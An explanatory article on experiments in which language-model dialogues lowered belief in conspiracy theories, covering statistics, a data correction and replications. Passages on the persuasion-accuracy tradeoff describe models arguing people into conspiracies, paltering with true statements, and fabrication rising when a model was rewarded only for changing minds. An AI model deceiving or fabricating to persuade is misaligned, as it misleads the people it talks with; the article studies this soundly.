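# Accurate persuasion: how AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories

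## Conspiracy beliefs, persuasion and two kinds of accuracy

A conspiracy theory explains events as the secret, harmful work of powerful people. Some are true, but many popular ones are false, and psychologists have long treated belief in them as a classic example of belief that evidence cannot shift. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations of about eight minutes with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20 percent. The drop was still present two months later, and a professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 of the model's claims true. The researchers' corrected data, released in September 2026 as *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, cover 2,044 believers and show a similar drop.

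*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that the methods that made models more persuasive about politics also made their claims less accurate. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that several models could argue people into conspiracy theories about as well as out of them. These later findings raise the question of when, if ever, an AI has to give up accuracy to persuade people.

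### Why researchers expected evidence to fail

The best-known explanation of conspiracy belief is based on people's motives. In *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) sorted these into epistemic motives (understanding events and feeling certain about them), existential motives (feeling safe and in control) and social motives (thinking well of oneself and one's group). The research they reviewed partly supports this explanation. People believe more in conspiracies when they feel unable to control what happens to them, and people on the losing side in politics appear to believe in them more than those on the winning side.

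Refuting a belief that meets a need leaves the need in place, so the believer has a reason to look for a way around the refutation. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which people reach conclusions because they want them to be true and ignore or explain away contrary evidence. Group identity adds to the pressure, since dropping a theory can mean breaking with friends who share it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) also cites scholars who doubt that believers are trying to track the truth at all and who see professed belief as a signal to one's group. Conspiracy theories are also hard to refute because a competent plotter would hide the evidence, so missing evidence fits the theory. Believers can also suspect anyone who argues against the theory of being part of the plot.

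The measured links between motives and belief are weak, though. Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2024), in *Reasons to Believe*, pooled 279 studies with 137,406 participants and found correlations of .14 for epistemic motives and .16 for existential and social ones. Squaring these correlations shows that each kind of motive shares less than 3 percent of its variation with belief. The links were weaker still in experiments, which are better evidence of cause than surveys. Douglas and colleagues had also found little sign that conspiracy theories satisfy the needs that draw people to them. In several experiments, exposure to a conspiracy theory left people feeling less in control. They cautioned that those experiments mostly used students and survey panelists who did not believe such theories, and that a theory may still comfort people who already feel shut out of society. So needs explain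 a little about who takes up a conspiracy theory, which is a separate question from whether a believer would give it up after hearing a good argument.

### Measuring a change of belief

The other reason for pessimism was that corrections had a weak record, and judging how weak requires some statistics. In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to a treatment group, which here talks with the AI about the conspiracy theory, or to a control group, which talks with it about something else, such as cats and dogs. The groups start out alike on average, so a later difference between them is evidence that the treatment had an effect. The control group matters because people who give a high rating once tend to give a somewhat lower one the next time, even if nothing has happened in between, which is called regression to the mean. If, for example, belief fell by 15 points on a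 0–100 scale in the treatment group and by 2 points in the control group, the persuasive effect would be the difference, 13 points.

A 95% confidence interval, say 10 to 16 points, indicates how much chance might have affected that estimate. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. When the interval excludes zero, researchers usually conclude that the treatment had an effect.

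Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The result is Cohen's *d*, or Hedges' *g* after a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of 0.16 is about 3 points.

Costello and colleagues cited that 0.16 in 2024 as the effect of earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy belief. It comes from *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis in which the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz combined 273 effects from 56 samples and 27,996 people. In an interview with Dolan (2026) for *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, he compared the usual result to dimming a light. In an earlier review, *The efficacy of interventions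 in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023) examined 25 studies and judged most of the interventions ineffective. Ordinary factual counterarguments had effects between 0.13 and 0.29. Two of the three large effects came from refuting a theory before people encountered it, which doesn't help with someone who already believes it.

The GPT-4 Turbo dialogues had standardised effects of 0.79 and 1.15 in the two original experiments. These are much larger than the earlier average of 0.16, but the comparison somewhat overstates the AI's advantage. The earlier average combines direct rebuttals with very different interventions, such as exercises that encourage analytical thinking, and 82 percent of the studies behind it were at high risk of bias. Standardised effects are also larger when participants start with similar beliefs. The 2026 experiments on promoting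 conspiracy theories recruited people who were unsure about the theory they named. In those experiments, a fall of 12.1 points equalled 1.06 standard deviations, so one standard deviation was only about 11 points. In a group with a standard deviation of 25 points, the same fall would be an effect of about 0.5. Changes in points on the 0–100 scale are therefore easier to interpret.

### The tailoring hypothesis

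Costello and colleagues instead attributed the weak record to counterarguments that were too general. Committed believers often know a lot about their theory and can cite evidence a sceptic has never heard of, and that evidence varies from one believer to the next. Of two people who think the US government staged the September 11 attacks, one may point to the collapse of a third tower and the other to unusual trading in airline shares, and a leaflet about the hijackers' flight training would address neither claim.

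On this view, even committed believers should become less convinced when someone answers their own reasons with good enough evidence, whereas better evidence should make little difference if psychological needs sustain the belief. Stasielowicz's results mildly support tailoring. He estimated that interventions could have effects above 0.3 if they combined several good practices, including fact-checking the theory's claims and fitting the content to the specific belief. A proper test needs a debunker who knows something about every theory a stranger might name, but Costello and colleagues note in *Just the Facts* that any human debunker knows only a small fraction of the relevant evidence.

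A large language model comes closer, because it can draw on material about thousands of subjects and respond to whatever a person has just written. It is a computer program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next, and developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. However, it can produce false statements, which researchers call hallucinations, as fluently as true ones.

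The operator steers the model with a system prompt, written instructions that come before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. In the 2024 experiments, the system prompt contained an instruction to refute the theory, along with the participant's own description of the theory, reasons for believing it and strength of belief. An experimenter can make the same model argue for the theory by rewriting a few sentences of the prompt. The researchers call arguing against the theory "debunking" and arguing for it "bunking". Experimenters can also vary accuracy on purpose by using the prompt to permit or forbid invented evidence.

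### Claim accuracy and conclusion accuracy

A persuasive conversation can be accurate in two senses. Claim accuracy is the share of the AI's individual factual statements that fact-checking rates as true, or their average rating. Conclusion accuracy is whether the overall belief the AI argues for is true. Costello and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2026 paper on promoting conspiracies, using the terms "local" and "global" truth.

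True statements can lead people to a false conclusion, as an invented case shows. A town changes its water supplier in March. The mayor's brother-in-law owns shares in the new company. In April the local clinic treats twice as many stomach complaints as it did in February, and the council refuses to publish the contract. Each of these four statements would pass a fact-check, but someone who hears them in that order may well conclude that the council is knowingly letting a relative's company poison the town. That conclusion is false. A stomach virus went round the whole region in April, including towns with other suppliers, daily tests found nothing wrong with the water, and the council never publishes contracts before the end of the year.

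Paltering is misleading someone with statements that are each true. It works by omission and arrangement, so counting false claims will not reveal it. Conversely, a speaker can support a true conclusion with a false claim, for example by defending the moon landings with an invented quotation. Debunking can also mislead people. About 1 percent of the participants in the 2024 experiments named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of drug experiments. A model that talked them out of it would have left them believing something false, however accurate its individual claims.

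Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, matters more when persuaders aren't free to lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) covers 3,563 conversations in which a human or an AI tried to influence someone's answer to a question. Only 51 of those conversations (1.4 percent) contained misleading statements but no false ones, so counting false claims would have caught most of the deception. When a persuader is told to say only true things, paltering is the main form of deception left. It is also harder to spot, since the judges in that study agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

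### Three readings of the tradeoff

The persuasion-accuracy tradeoff is the pattern in which changes that make an AI more persuasive also make its statements less accurate. People may use the term for claims of very different strength, and it is possible to reject one and accept another.

Some simple mathematics helps to separate them. Let P(m) be the persuasive effect of a message m. Accurate messages are a subset of all messages, so

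max P(m) over accurate messages ≤ max P(m) over all messages.

A persuader who is free to lie can still choose to tell the truth, so the freedom to lie never lowers the best result available, though it may not raise it. In their 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues give arguments for both a small advantage from lying and a large one. People respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, and a true conclusion usually has more and better evidence behind it, which would keep the advantage small. But a listener in the middle of a conversation has little chance to check a statistic, so an invented fact may persuade as well as a real one, and the persuader can make it as compelling as the case requires.

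On the strongest reading, highly persuasive messages cannot be accurate, so the left-hand side of the inequality is always low. One good counterexample would refute this reading. It would be a conversation that has a large persuasive effect, measured against a control group, and whose claims are accurate and conclusion true. The GPT-4 Turbo dialogues are the obvious candidate. How good a counterexample they are depends on whether the 128 claims the fact-checker checked were typical of the thousands of conversations, and on whether the model left out anything that would have changed the listener's mind.

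On a more modest reading, a model may persuade well with accurate claims, but each attempt to make it more persuasive may add falsehoods. Suppose a model shifts belief by 10 points with 95 percent of its claims true, and a new prompt increases the shift to 12 points but lowers the share of true claims to 85 percent. Accurate persuasion was possible, but the last 2 points came with a loss of accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues measured this kind of pattern across 19 models. A method that makes a model more persuasive without lowering its accuracy would be evidence against this reading, as would an instruction to be truthful that improves accuracy without reducing persuasion.

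Even where the marginal pattern appears, falsehoods may not cause the persuasion. A model pushed to produce more facts may run out of those it can state reliably and start making mistakes. The number of claims would then drive persuasion, and the errors would be a side effect of producing more claims. To test this, researchers would need to vary the accuracy of the claims while keeping their number the same, and measure whether persuasion changes.

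The last reading is about selection. Developers can have a model write several replies and keep the one most likely to change the listener's mind, or they can train the model to produce more replies like the ones chosen. Either method can make false claims more common without anyone asking for lies, if false claims make replies more persuasive. Suppose 20 percent of a model's drafts contain a false claim, and those drafts are twice as likely to be chosen as the others. Then 33 percent of the chosen drafts contain a false claim. If the model learns to write like the chosen drafts and the process repeats, the share rises to 50 percent and then to 67. If listeners recognise false claims, so that drafts containing them are only half as likely to be chosen, the share instead falls from 20 to 11 percent in the first round.

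This reading would be weakened if a model trained purely to change minds stayed accurate in a setting where false claims do convince. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) instead reports that misaligned behaviour, including fabrication, increased substantially when a model was rewarded only for shifting belief. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and the paper attributes the increase to a reward that did not distinguish honest strategies from dishonest ones. Combining a reward that took honesty into account with explicit guidance on strategy and a better starting model could improve both conduct and persuasiveness. If that holds with human listeners and in other domains, the loss of accuracy depends on what developers choose to reward, and they can avoid at least part of it.

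## The GPT-4 experiments and the correction of their data

The GPT-4 Turbo dialogues are a useful test case for accurate persuasion only if they changed what people believed. Costello and colleagues tested this in two experiments in early 2024. The participants were Americans who take online surveys for pay, selected with quotas to resemble the country in age, gender, race and ethnicity. The researchers later corrected their data for errors in participant screening and in the public dataset, leaving 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2.

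### Describing and rating the belief

In Study 1, participants first rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the moon landings took place in a film studio. After an unrelated task, they wrote about a theory they found credible, whether or not it was among the 15, and described the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into one sentence. The researchers instructed it to write an assertion that the participant would agree with, leave out the supporting evidence and avoid calling the belief a conspiracy theory. For example, an answer about extra gunshots in Dallas and Lyndon Johnson's ambitions might become a statement that powerful people plotted to kill President Kennedy.

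Participants rated this sentence, which states their focal belief, from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). They rated the same sentence again after the conversation, so each person's two ratings are comparable even though everyone had a different theory. The change in this rating is the main result.

About 72 percent of the people in Study 1 named a conspiracy theory they believed, somewhat more than earlier surveys had suggested. The list of 15 theories may have prompted some of these answers, so the researchers dropped it for Study 2. Instead, they explained that some theories trace major events to secret plans, and asked whether participants found any of them compelling. They also disabled pasting so that participants could not easily have another chatbot write their answers. About 65 percent still named a theory they believed.

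### The conversation

In the system prompt, the researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" the participant to stop believing the theory. The model received the theory, its rating, and the participant's written reasons, which served as the first message so that the model could begin by answering them. The other instructions were to build on the person's own reasoning, let them reflect on their beliefs, and use simple language. The researchers did not ask for accurate claims, or even for evidence, so the high accuracy that the fact-checker later found was how the model argued by default.

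The conversation lasted three rounds. The model had no internet access, so its arguments relied on its training. The researchers set no limit on the length of its replies, which were often hundreds of words long, with headings and lists. In Neuroscience News, Costello described the replies as page-long, detailed accounts of why the theory was false, and said that reading them had made him less sceptical of the results. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. One, who had written about the Illuminati, told the model that its answer was the first that "made real, logical, sense".

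The researchers opened a similar dialogue to the public at debunkbot.com, and in *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) described a conversation there that went less smoothly. He suggested that COVID-19 had leaked from a laboratory, since the first outbreak was close to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The model replied that it was natural to question such coincidences, but argued against a leak. Dollman then raised distrust of large organisations and possible bias among scientists. The model called these important points and went on arguing, but he found it evasive when he pressed for particulars. Later he asked for the single piece of evidence most damaging to the laboratory theory, and the answer was the most convincing thing the model had written so far. He concluded that the model was too reactive, answering each objection as it came when it could have led with its best evidence.

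The example also shows a limit of the design. The prompt fixes the model's side before the conversation starts, even though the origin of the virus is still in dispute. In a second conversation, Dollman gave a 55 percent chance to the idea that ketogenic diets do more than cut calories, and the model argued as if he had been certain of something absurd. With these instructions, a model pushes belief down whether or not it was too high. In the experiments, though, belief did not fall significantly among the few people who named a conspiracy that really happened.

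About 40 percent of participants were in the control group and had similarly structured conversations about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. In the pet conversations, the model was instructed to disagree and look for points of argument, so those participants also debated an AI for three rounds. Belief in the focal theory did not differ significantly between the three control topics, which suggests that debating an AI does not by itself lower that belief. However, no group read a general rebuttal of its theory, so the experiments measure the effect of the whole dialogue and cannot isolate the effect of tailoring the arguments to each participant.

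### Screening the participants

Before the main survey, participants wrote a few sentences about why they take surveys, and GPT-4 Turbo rated how coherent their answers were. People who failed this test or a later attention check could not continue. The researchers then excluded from the analysis anyone who did not name a genuine conspiracy theory, who rated their belief in the theory below 50, or whose theory the model had summarised wrongly.

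All three rules rely on information from before the conversation, so they could not favour people whom the AI had convinced. Few participants dropped out after random assignment (1.8 percent in Study 1 and 3.7 percent in Study 2), and the rates were similar in the treatment and control groups. The groups began with similar levels of belief (83.6 and 84.1 points in Study 1, and 80.7 and 81.5 in Study 2).

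The researchers also used GPT-4 Turbo to identify which answers described a genuine conspiracy theory. To check its classifications, Costello classified 200 answers himself. His agreement with the model's main classification was 0.80 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also tried a stricter definition, keeping only theories that qualified under all four versions of the classification. The effects were slightly larger, so doubtful cases had not inflated the result.

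### How far belief fell

Costello and colleagues give the corrected sample sizes and restate the main findings in the summary of their 2026 data.

| | Corrected data (2026) | Original article (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, after screening | 748 | 774 |
| Study 2, after screening | 1,346 | 1,553 |
| Total in the summary | 2,044 | 2,190 |
| Average fall in belief | about 20% | about 20% |
| Effect after two months | still present | still present |

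The corrected total of 2,044 is 50 lower than the sum of the two samples because it counts only people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The revised summary states the effect as a percentage. The 2024 article also states it in points, which the researchers estimated with an equation of this form:

belief after = *a* + *b* × treatment + *c* × belief before

Treatment is 1 for people who discussed their theory and 0 for the control group. The coefficient *b* is the persuasive effect, adjusted for people's initial belief. In the original analysis, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in Study 1 (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7, *d* = 1.15). In Study 2 the difference was 12.3 points (10.1 to 14.7, *d* = 0.79).

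The 20 percent reduction is relative to people's initial belief. In Study 1, average belief in the treatment group fell by 21.4 percent, or about 18 points, from 83.6 to roughly 66. In the control group it fell by 1 percent, or about 1 point. In Study 2, average belief in the treatment group fell by 19.4 percent, or about 16 points, to roughly 65, while in the control group it fell by about 2 points.

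After the conversation, the average participant still leaned towards believing the theory, since 65 lies between "uncertain" and "probably true". Some people changed their minds much more. In Study 1, 27.4 percent of the treatment group ended below 50, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group, so the conversation led about one believer in four to think the theory more likely false than true.

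Asking people to write out their reasons could itself have affected how they rated the theory. Study 1 allowed a check on this, because 303 participants named a theory very close to one of the 15 they had rated before writing anything. Their ratings of those original items fell by 12.0 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (confidence interval 7.5 to 16.6). This effect is smaller than the main estimate but still clearly above zero.

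The researchers also tried the dialogue on people from Lucid, a survey marketplace with less attentive participants who rarely do academic studies. Only 211 of 901 passed the screening, and 101 of them counted as believers. Their belief fell by 11 points from an average of 88. There was no control group, so some of that fall may be regression to the mean, but probably not much, since belief in the control groups of the main experiments fell by only 1 or 2 points.

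None of these checks rules out the possibility that some participants lowered their ratings to be agreeable, since they could easily guess what the AI was meant to persuade them of. This explanation is less likely if the ratings stay down for weeks after the conversation.

### Ten days and two months later

Costello and colleagues contacted the Study 1 participants again after ten days and two months. Average belief in the treatment group had changed from its level right after the conversation by 0.6 points at the first follow-up and 0.03 points at the second. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. The confidence interval for the second runs from −2.2 to 2.3 points, so a substantial rebound is unlikely among the people who answered.

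About 16 percent of participants were missing from the follow-up at ten days and nearly a third at two months, with similar proportions in the treatment and control groups. In the treatment group, those who came back had started with about the same level of belief as those who didn't. That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out bias, because people who had gone back to believing the theory might have been less willing to take part again.

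As a check, the researchers assumed that the missing participants had returned to their original belief, and the effect was still 12.7 points (9.5 to 15.9). But they put the missing share at 14 percent, which is much closer to the loss at ten days than at two months. With a third of participants missing, the same assumption would reduce an effect of 16.8 points to about 11. That would still be large compared with the effects of earlier attempts to correct conspiracy beliefs.

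Costello and colleagues take the lasting change as a sign that people had thought the arguments through. They draw on an established theory of persuasion, which holds that changes of opinion tend to last when people have weighed the arguments, while the influence of emotional appeals and other superficial cues tends to fade. This evidence is indirect, because every treated participant in these experiments talked to a model with the same instructions. To show that the arguments caused the lasting change, researchers would need to vary how the model argued and compare the results.

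### Other theories and intended actions

Each conversation dealt with a single theory, but the Study 1 participants also rated the 15 well-known theories again afterwards. Average belief in the theories that did not match the participant's focal belief fell by 3.1 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.6 points in the control group. The change was small partly because the average rating had been only about 38 to begin with. For theories that a participant had initially rated above 50, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and by 3.3 in the control group. This difference of about 6 points is roughly a third of the effect on the focal belief. After two months it was still 5.3 points (2.3 to 8.4).

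The researchers interpret this as a weakening of people's wider conspiratorial outlook. The data fit that interpretation, but they also fit a narrower explanation, that people applied particular points from the conversation, such as how hard it is to keep a large plot secret, to the other theories on the list.

In Study 2, people in the treatment group said they were more inclined to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory (a standardised effect of 0.39) and to ignore or argue with people who believed it (0.42). The treatment did not detectably reduce their willingness to join a protest in support of the theory (−0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.03), but few people had wanted to join one in the first place, so there was little room for a decrease.

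The protest result comes from only the second of Study 2's two rounds, because the first version of the question had not specified whether the protest was for or against the theory. In the second round, the researchers also tried to measure an action. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each participant a petition that was supposed to oppose their theory, and the researchers recorded who wanted to sign. But for someone who believed the government was hiding aliens, it wrote a call for greater transparency about aliens, which a believer would support. Other people judged 404 of the petitions, and a majority agreed that the petition opposed the theory in only 199 cases, so the researchers discarded the measure. The experiments' evidence about behavior is therefore limited to what people said they would do.

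### Topics and committed believers

To compare topics, the researchers used an algorithm to group statements with similar meanings. Theories about the Kennedy assassination formed the largest group, and 29 percent of the theories were too unusual to fit into any group. The effect did not differ detectably between topics, and it was statistically significant for all but one of the 12 topics that each made up more than 1 percent of the sample. Belief in theories about fraud in the 2020 US presidential election fell by 10.6 points (5.5 to 15.7), and belief in theories about COVID-19 fell by 11.8 points (7.0 to 16.6). These intervals are wide, so there could be moderate differences between topics that the experiments were too small to detect.

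People who were very sure of their theory were not much harder to persuade than the rest. The effect varied with prior belief along a U-shaped curve, but this accounted for only about 0.2 percent of the variation in ratings after the conversation. In the Lucid sample, the ratings of the 57 people who started at 90 or higher fell by about 12 points, much like everyone else's.

The effect varied more clearly with how important the theory was to the participant. In Study 2, participants rated its importance to their beliefs or their understanding of the world from 0 to 8. Among those who gave the highest rating, the effect was 5.8 points, about half the study's average, and the confidence interval (0.3 to 11.4) barely excluded zero. The average importance rating was only about 3.5, so the main result mostly describes people who believed a theory without basing much of their outlook on it.

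The motive-based explanation of conspiracy belief is also strongest here, since the participants most attached to their beliefs resisted more. But their belief still fell on average, which would be surprising if evidence had no effect on them.

A generally conspiratorial outlook did less to reduce the effect. Among the tenth of participants who believed the most theories, endorsing nearly all of the 15 on the list, the dialogue lowered belief by 9.1 points (2.7 to 15.4). Political orientation, education and gender made no consistent difference, but the effect was larger among people with more trust in institutions and in AI. The researchers also ran a causal forest, a machine-learning method for finding subgroups in which a treatment works better or worse. The estimated reductions ranged from 6.6 to 20.5 points, so there was no subgroup in which the dialogue would be expected to raise belief.

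All of these people had agreed to take a survey for money. Costello and colleagues point out that they did not test activists or people who attend conspiracy-related events, and that many entrenched believers would never choose to talk to such a chatbot.

Data from unpaid visitors are hard to interpret. More than 30,000 people visited debunkbot.com after the press coverage, but only a small share finished a conversation. Costello gave Dollman access to the results. Of those who finished and agreed to share their data, 61 percent became less certain of the theory they had named, 23 percent did not change and 17 percent became more certain. The most common pattern, at 9 percent, was a rating of 100 both before and after.

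These visitors were mostly Democrats with university degrees, and some were plainly joking. Dollman also kept people who had not believed their theory at the start. He had no control group, so his figures cannot show how much the dialogue changed anyone's mind. They do illustrate that an average fall in belief can include a fair number of people whose ratings went up.

### The correction

The article appeared in *Science* in September 2024, and in February 2026 it won a prize from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes the journal. By mid-June 2026, *Science* had issued an editorial expression of concern, a notice about a possible problem that the editors are still examining.

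The notice concerned two errors, according to *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a news release by Phelan, the journal's communications director. The screening rules in the analysis code differed from those described in the article, and a mistake in merging code had added spliced rows to the public dataset. The authors had investigated after learning that others would have trouble reproducing some published values. They sent the journal their raw data and a corrected analysis, and reported that the new results matched the old ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

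At that stage, readers had only the authors' assurance that none of the findings would change. Costello gave it in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, but declined to provide details while the journal was reviewing the new analysis.

Some of the problems with screening are visible in the 2024 article itself. It reports that 1,190 people began Study 1. Subtracting everyone it lists as lost or excluded leaves 753, but the article reports 774. For Study 2 it reports 1,553 participants, but its counts of men, women and people of another gender add up to 1,407. The article also says the researchers excluded everyone except the 90.6 percent of participants who found the model's summary of their theory accurate. Since 90.6 percent of 1,553 is 1,407, the larger total apparently includes people who should have been excluded.

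On 29 September 2026, Costello and colleagues deposited the corrected data in Dryad, a public research archive. They revised the samples and resolved some differences between the article and the code. The article had described robust standard errors, which allow for answers that vary more in some groups than in others. The correction uses ordinary standard errors, as the original code did. This choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects. The correction also restricts the protest result to the second round of Study 2.

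A fuller package in another archive, Zenodo, contains a list of the changes, corrected figures and a replacement for the article's supplementary materials. *Science* does not appear to have published its own correction by early December 2026, so its latest public statement on the article is still the expression of concern.

Some arithmetic shows how much the screening errors could have mattered if the corrected samples are just the old ones without the wrongly included people. Study 1 then loses 26 of its 774 participants. For the true effect to be only half of the published 16.8 points, those 26 people would need an average effect of about 258 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Study 2 loses 207 of its 1,553 participants. For its true effect to be 6 points rather than the published 12.3, the people removed would need an average effect of about 53 points, more than four times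 the published figure.

This calculation does not cover the spliced rows, which could have altered the data in other ways. Still, it makes the authors' account easy to believe, because screening errors of this size could shift the estimates by a few points without removing the effect.

The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that the episode shows why journals should rerun an article's full analysis from the authors' data and code before accepting it. He also said that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own, which do not depend on the faulty dataset.

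## Repeat experiments with other beliefs, models and groups

Nyhan's two Dartmouth experiments suggest that another team can get the same result, but he gave Retraction Watch no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Other researchers have published fuller results with different models and with beliefs that ought to be harder to change. Belief usually fell in these experiments too, though often by less than in 2024 and for a shorter time.

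### Antisemitism, COVID-19 and elections

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a hard test because they are centuries old and often go together with prejudice against Jews. For *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues asked about 2,400 American adults in January 2025 to rate six of these theories. The most popular was the claim that families such as the Rothschilds manipulate world events. Half of the participants (1,224 people) rated at least one theory above the midpoint of the scale. They described in their own words the theory they had rated highest, and one group of them then discussed it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was told to talk them out of it.

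A second group talked with Claude about working from home. A third group did the same, then read that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This message made the purpose of the experiment obvious without offering any argument, so it helps show whether people lower their ratings just to be agreeable.

Belief fell by 13.1 points more in the debunking group than in the group that only discussed working from home (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 15.7), which is similar to the effects in 2024. It fell by 9.3 points more than in the group that read the message (6.4 to 12.1). The message therefore reduced belief by only about 4 points. Politeness doesn't explain most of the effect, unless a long conversation puts people under much more pressure than a short message.

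Participants' reasons varied as much as the tailoring hypothesis assumes. For the conspiracy theory that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the make-up of the American population, 60 percent of the supporting claims were each made by only one participant. For the other five theories, the share was between 31 and 53 percent.

The researchers also measured how favourably people viewed Jews, again from 0 to 100. On average, the debunking conversation made no detectable difference (an increase of 1 point, with an interval from −0.6 to 2.5). However, among the 266 participants who had started below 50, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than in the control group (3.5 to 11.2). Rabb and colleagues had decided in advance to check whether the effect depended on people's initial attitude, which makes this less likely to be a chance finding. The result suggests that some prejudice is based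 on false beliefs and weakens when those beliefs weaken.

Conspiracy theories about health may matter more to the people who hold them than theories about the Kennedy assassination. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited Americans and Britons with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine, and analysed data from 554 of them. Participants who discussed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with Claude Sonnet 4 lowered their belief by 7.9 points (5.4 to 10.4) more than a control group that discussed the fire service. About 12 percent of them ended below the midpoint, compared with under 1 percent of the control group. The effect was larger, at 13.8 points, among those who thought they were talking to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had found no such difference with a wider range of theories in *Dialogues with large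 language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. Ballot and colleagues measured belief only right after the conversation.

Distrust of elections has become part of Republican identity in the United States, and earlier attempts to correct it with facts had largely failed. In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues tried a much more intensive method on 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 presidential election. The treatment group took an online course of about 24 modules, on subjects such as voting by non-citizens, and earned bonuses for correct quiz answers but not for changing their minds. The control group took a similar course on the branches of government.

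On a 0–100 scale, confidence in American elections rose by 9.6 points more in the treatment group, and by 14.7 points more among people who started below the midpoint. The results for the 2020 election were similar (10.9 and 15.2 points). This shows that facts can change a belief tied to party loyalty, but is only weak evidence about chatbots, because the AI was an optional tutor and did not debate anyone. The researchers also excluded people who did not want to join a long study, so the participants may have been unusually willing to learn.

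### Theories about events a few days old

The 2024 experiments mostly dealt with theories that people had been refuting for years, so the model had plenty of counterevidence to draw on. Much less is available just after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each run within days of a shooting. The first followed the July 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and included 789 American adults, 472 of whom held a conspiratorial view of it. The second followed the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and included 1,042 believers.

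Half of the participants had at least five rounds of conversation with Google's Gemini Pro (version 1.5 in the first experiment and 2.5 in the second), which had instructions to argue against their theory. The rest either debated cats and dogs with it or read a list of 15 facts about the event, with sources. These were the results for the belief that participants had described in their own words:

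| Event | Fall compared with the pet debate | Fall compared with the fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt on Trump's life | 7.0 points (*d* = 0.38) | 5.6 points (1.5 to 9.7) |
| Killing of Charlie Kirk | 7.5 points (*d* = 0.37) | 6.5 points (3.4 to 9.5) |

These effects are about half the size of those for older theories. In the Trump experiment, the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, so Gemini relied less on factual argument than models had with older theories. It more often pointed out how much was unknown, asked what evidence would change the person's mind, and recommended credible sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and in those conversations the model argued much as it did about older theories. The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, so the comparison cannot show which strategies worked.

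In 34 conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered. Seven of those people were among the believers in the main analysis, too few to affect the result. This is still a serious error in a conversation meant to correct false beliefs, and it is more likely when the event is newer than the model's training data.

People were also more likely to abandon the debunking conversation. In the Trump experiment, 32 people in that group dropped out, compared with three in the pet debate and none in the fact-sheet group. The main analysis assumed that the dropouts' beliefs had not changed. A harsher analysis removed the most favourable results from the groups with fewer dropouts. In that analysis, the debunking conversation's advantage over the fact sheet was no longer distinguishable from zero in the Trump experiment, but it still was in the Kirk experiment.

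Two months after the first experiment, following a second attempt on Trump's life, 270 of the believers answered new questions that tested whether the conversations had made people more sceptical about later events. The researchers did not ask about the original theories again. Believers in the debunking group had about half the odds of thinking that the truth would be hidden from most people (odds ratio 0.48, 0.29 to 0.78). An earlier abstract of the paper overstated this result by describing them as "half as likely" to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. If 50 percent of the control group had such a belief, an odds ratio of 0.48 would mean that 32 percent of the debunking group had it, while "half as likely" would mean 25 percent.

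The Kirk follow-up was larger and less encouraging. About a month later, 872 believers answered questions about an attack on a church in Michigan, and the debunking group was about as conspiratorial about it as the others (a difference of 0.5 points, with an interval from −3.3 to 2.4). Their belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants returned. The evidence that debunking one theory protects people against later ones is therefore weak.

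### Conversations compared with written information

An unrelated conversation is a good control for testing whether debunking works at all, but a health agency or school also needs to know whether a chatbot works better than a leaflet. The fact sheets in the two assassination experiments were a fairly weak comparison, because they listed facts about the event and were not written to rebut any particular theory.

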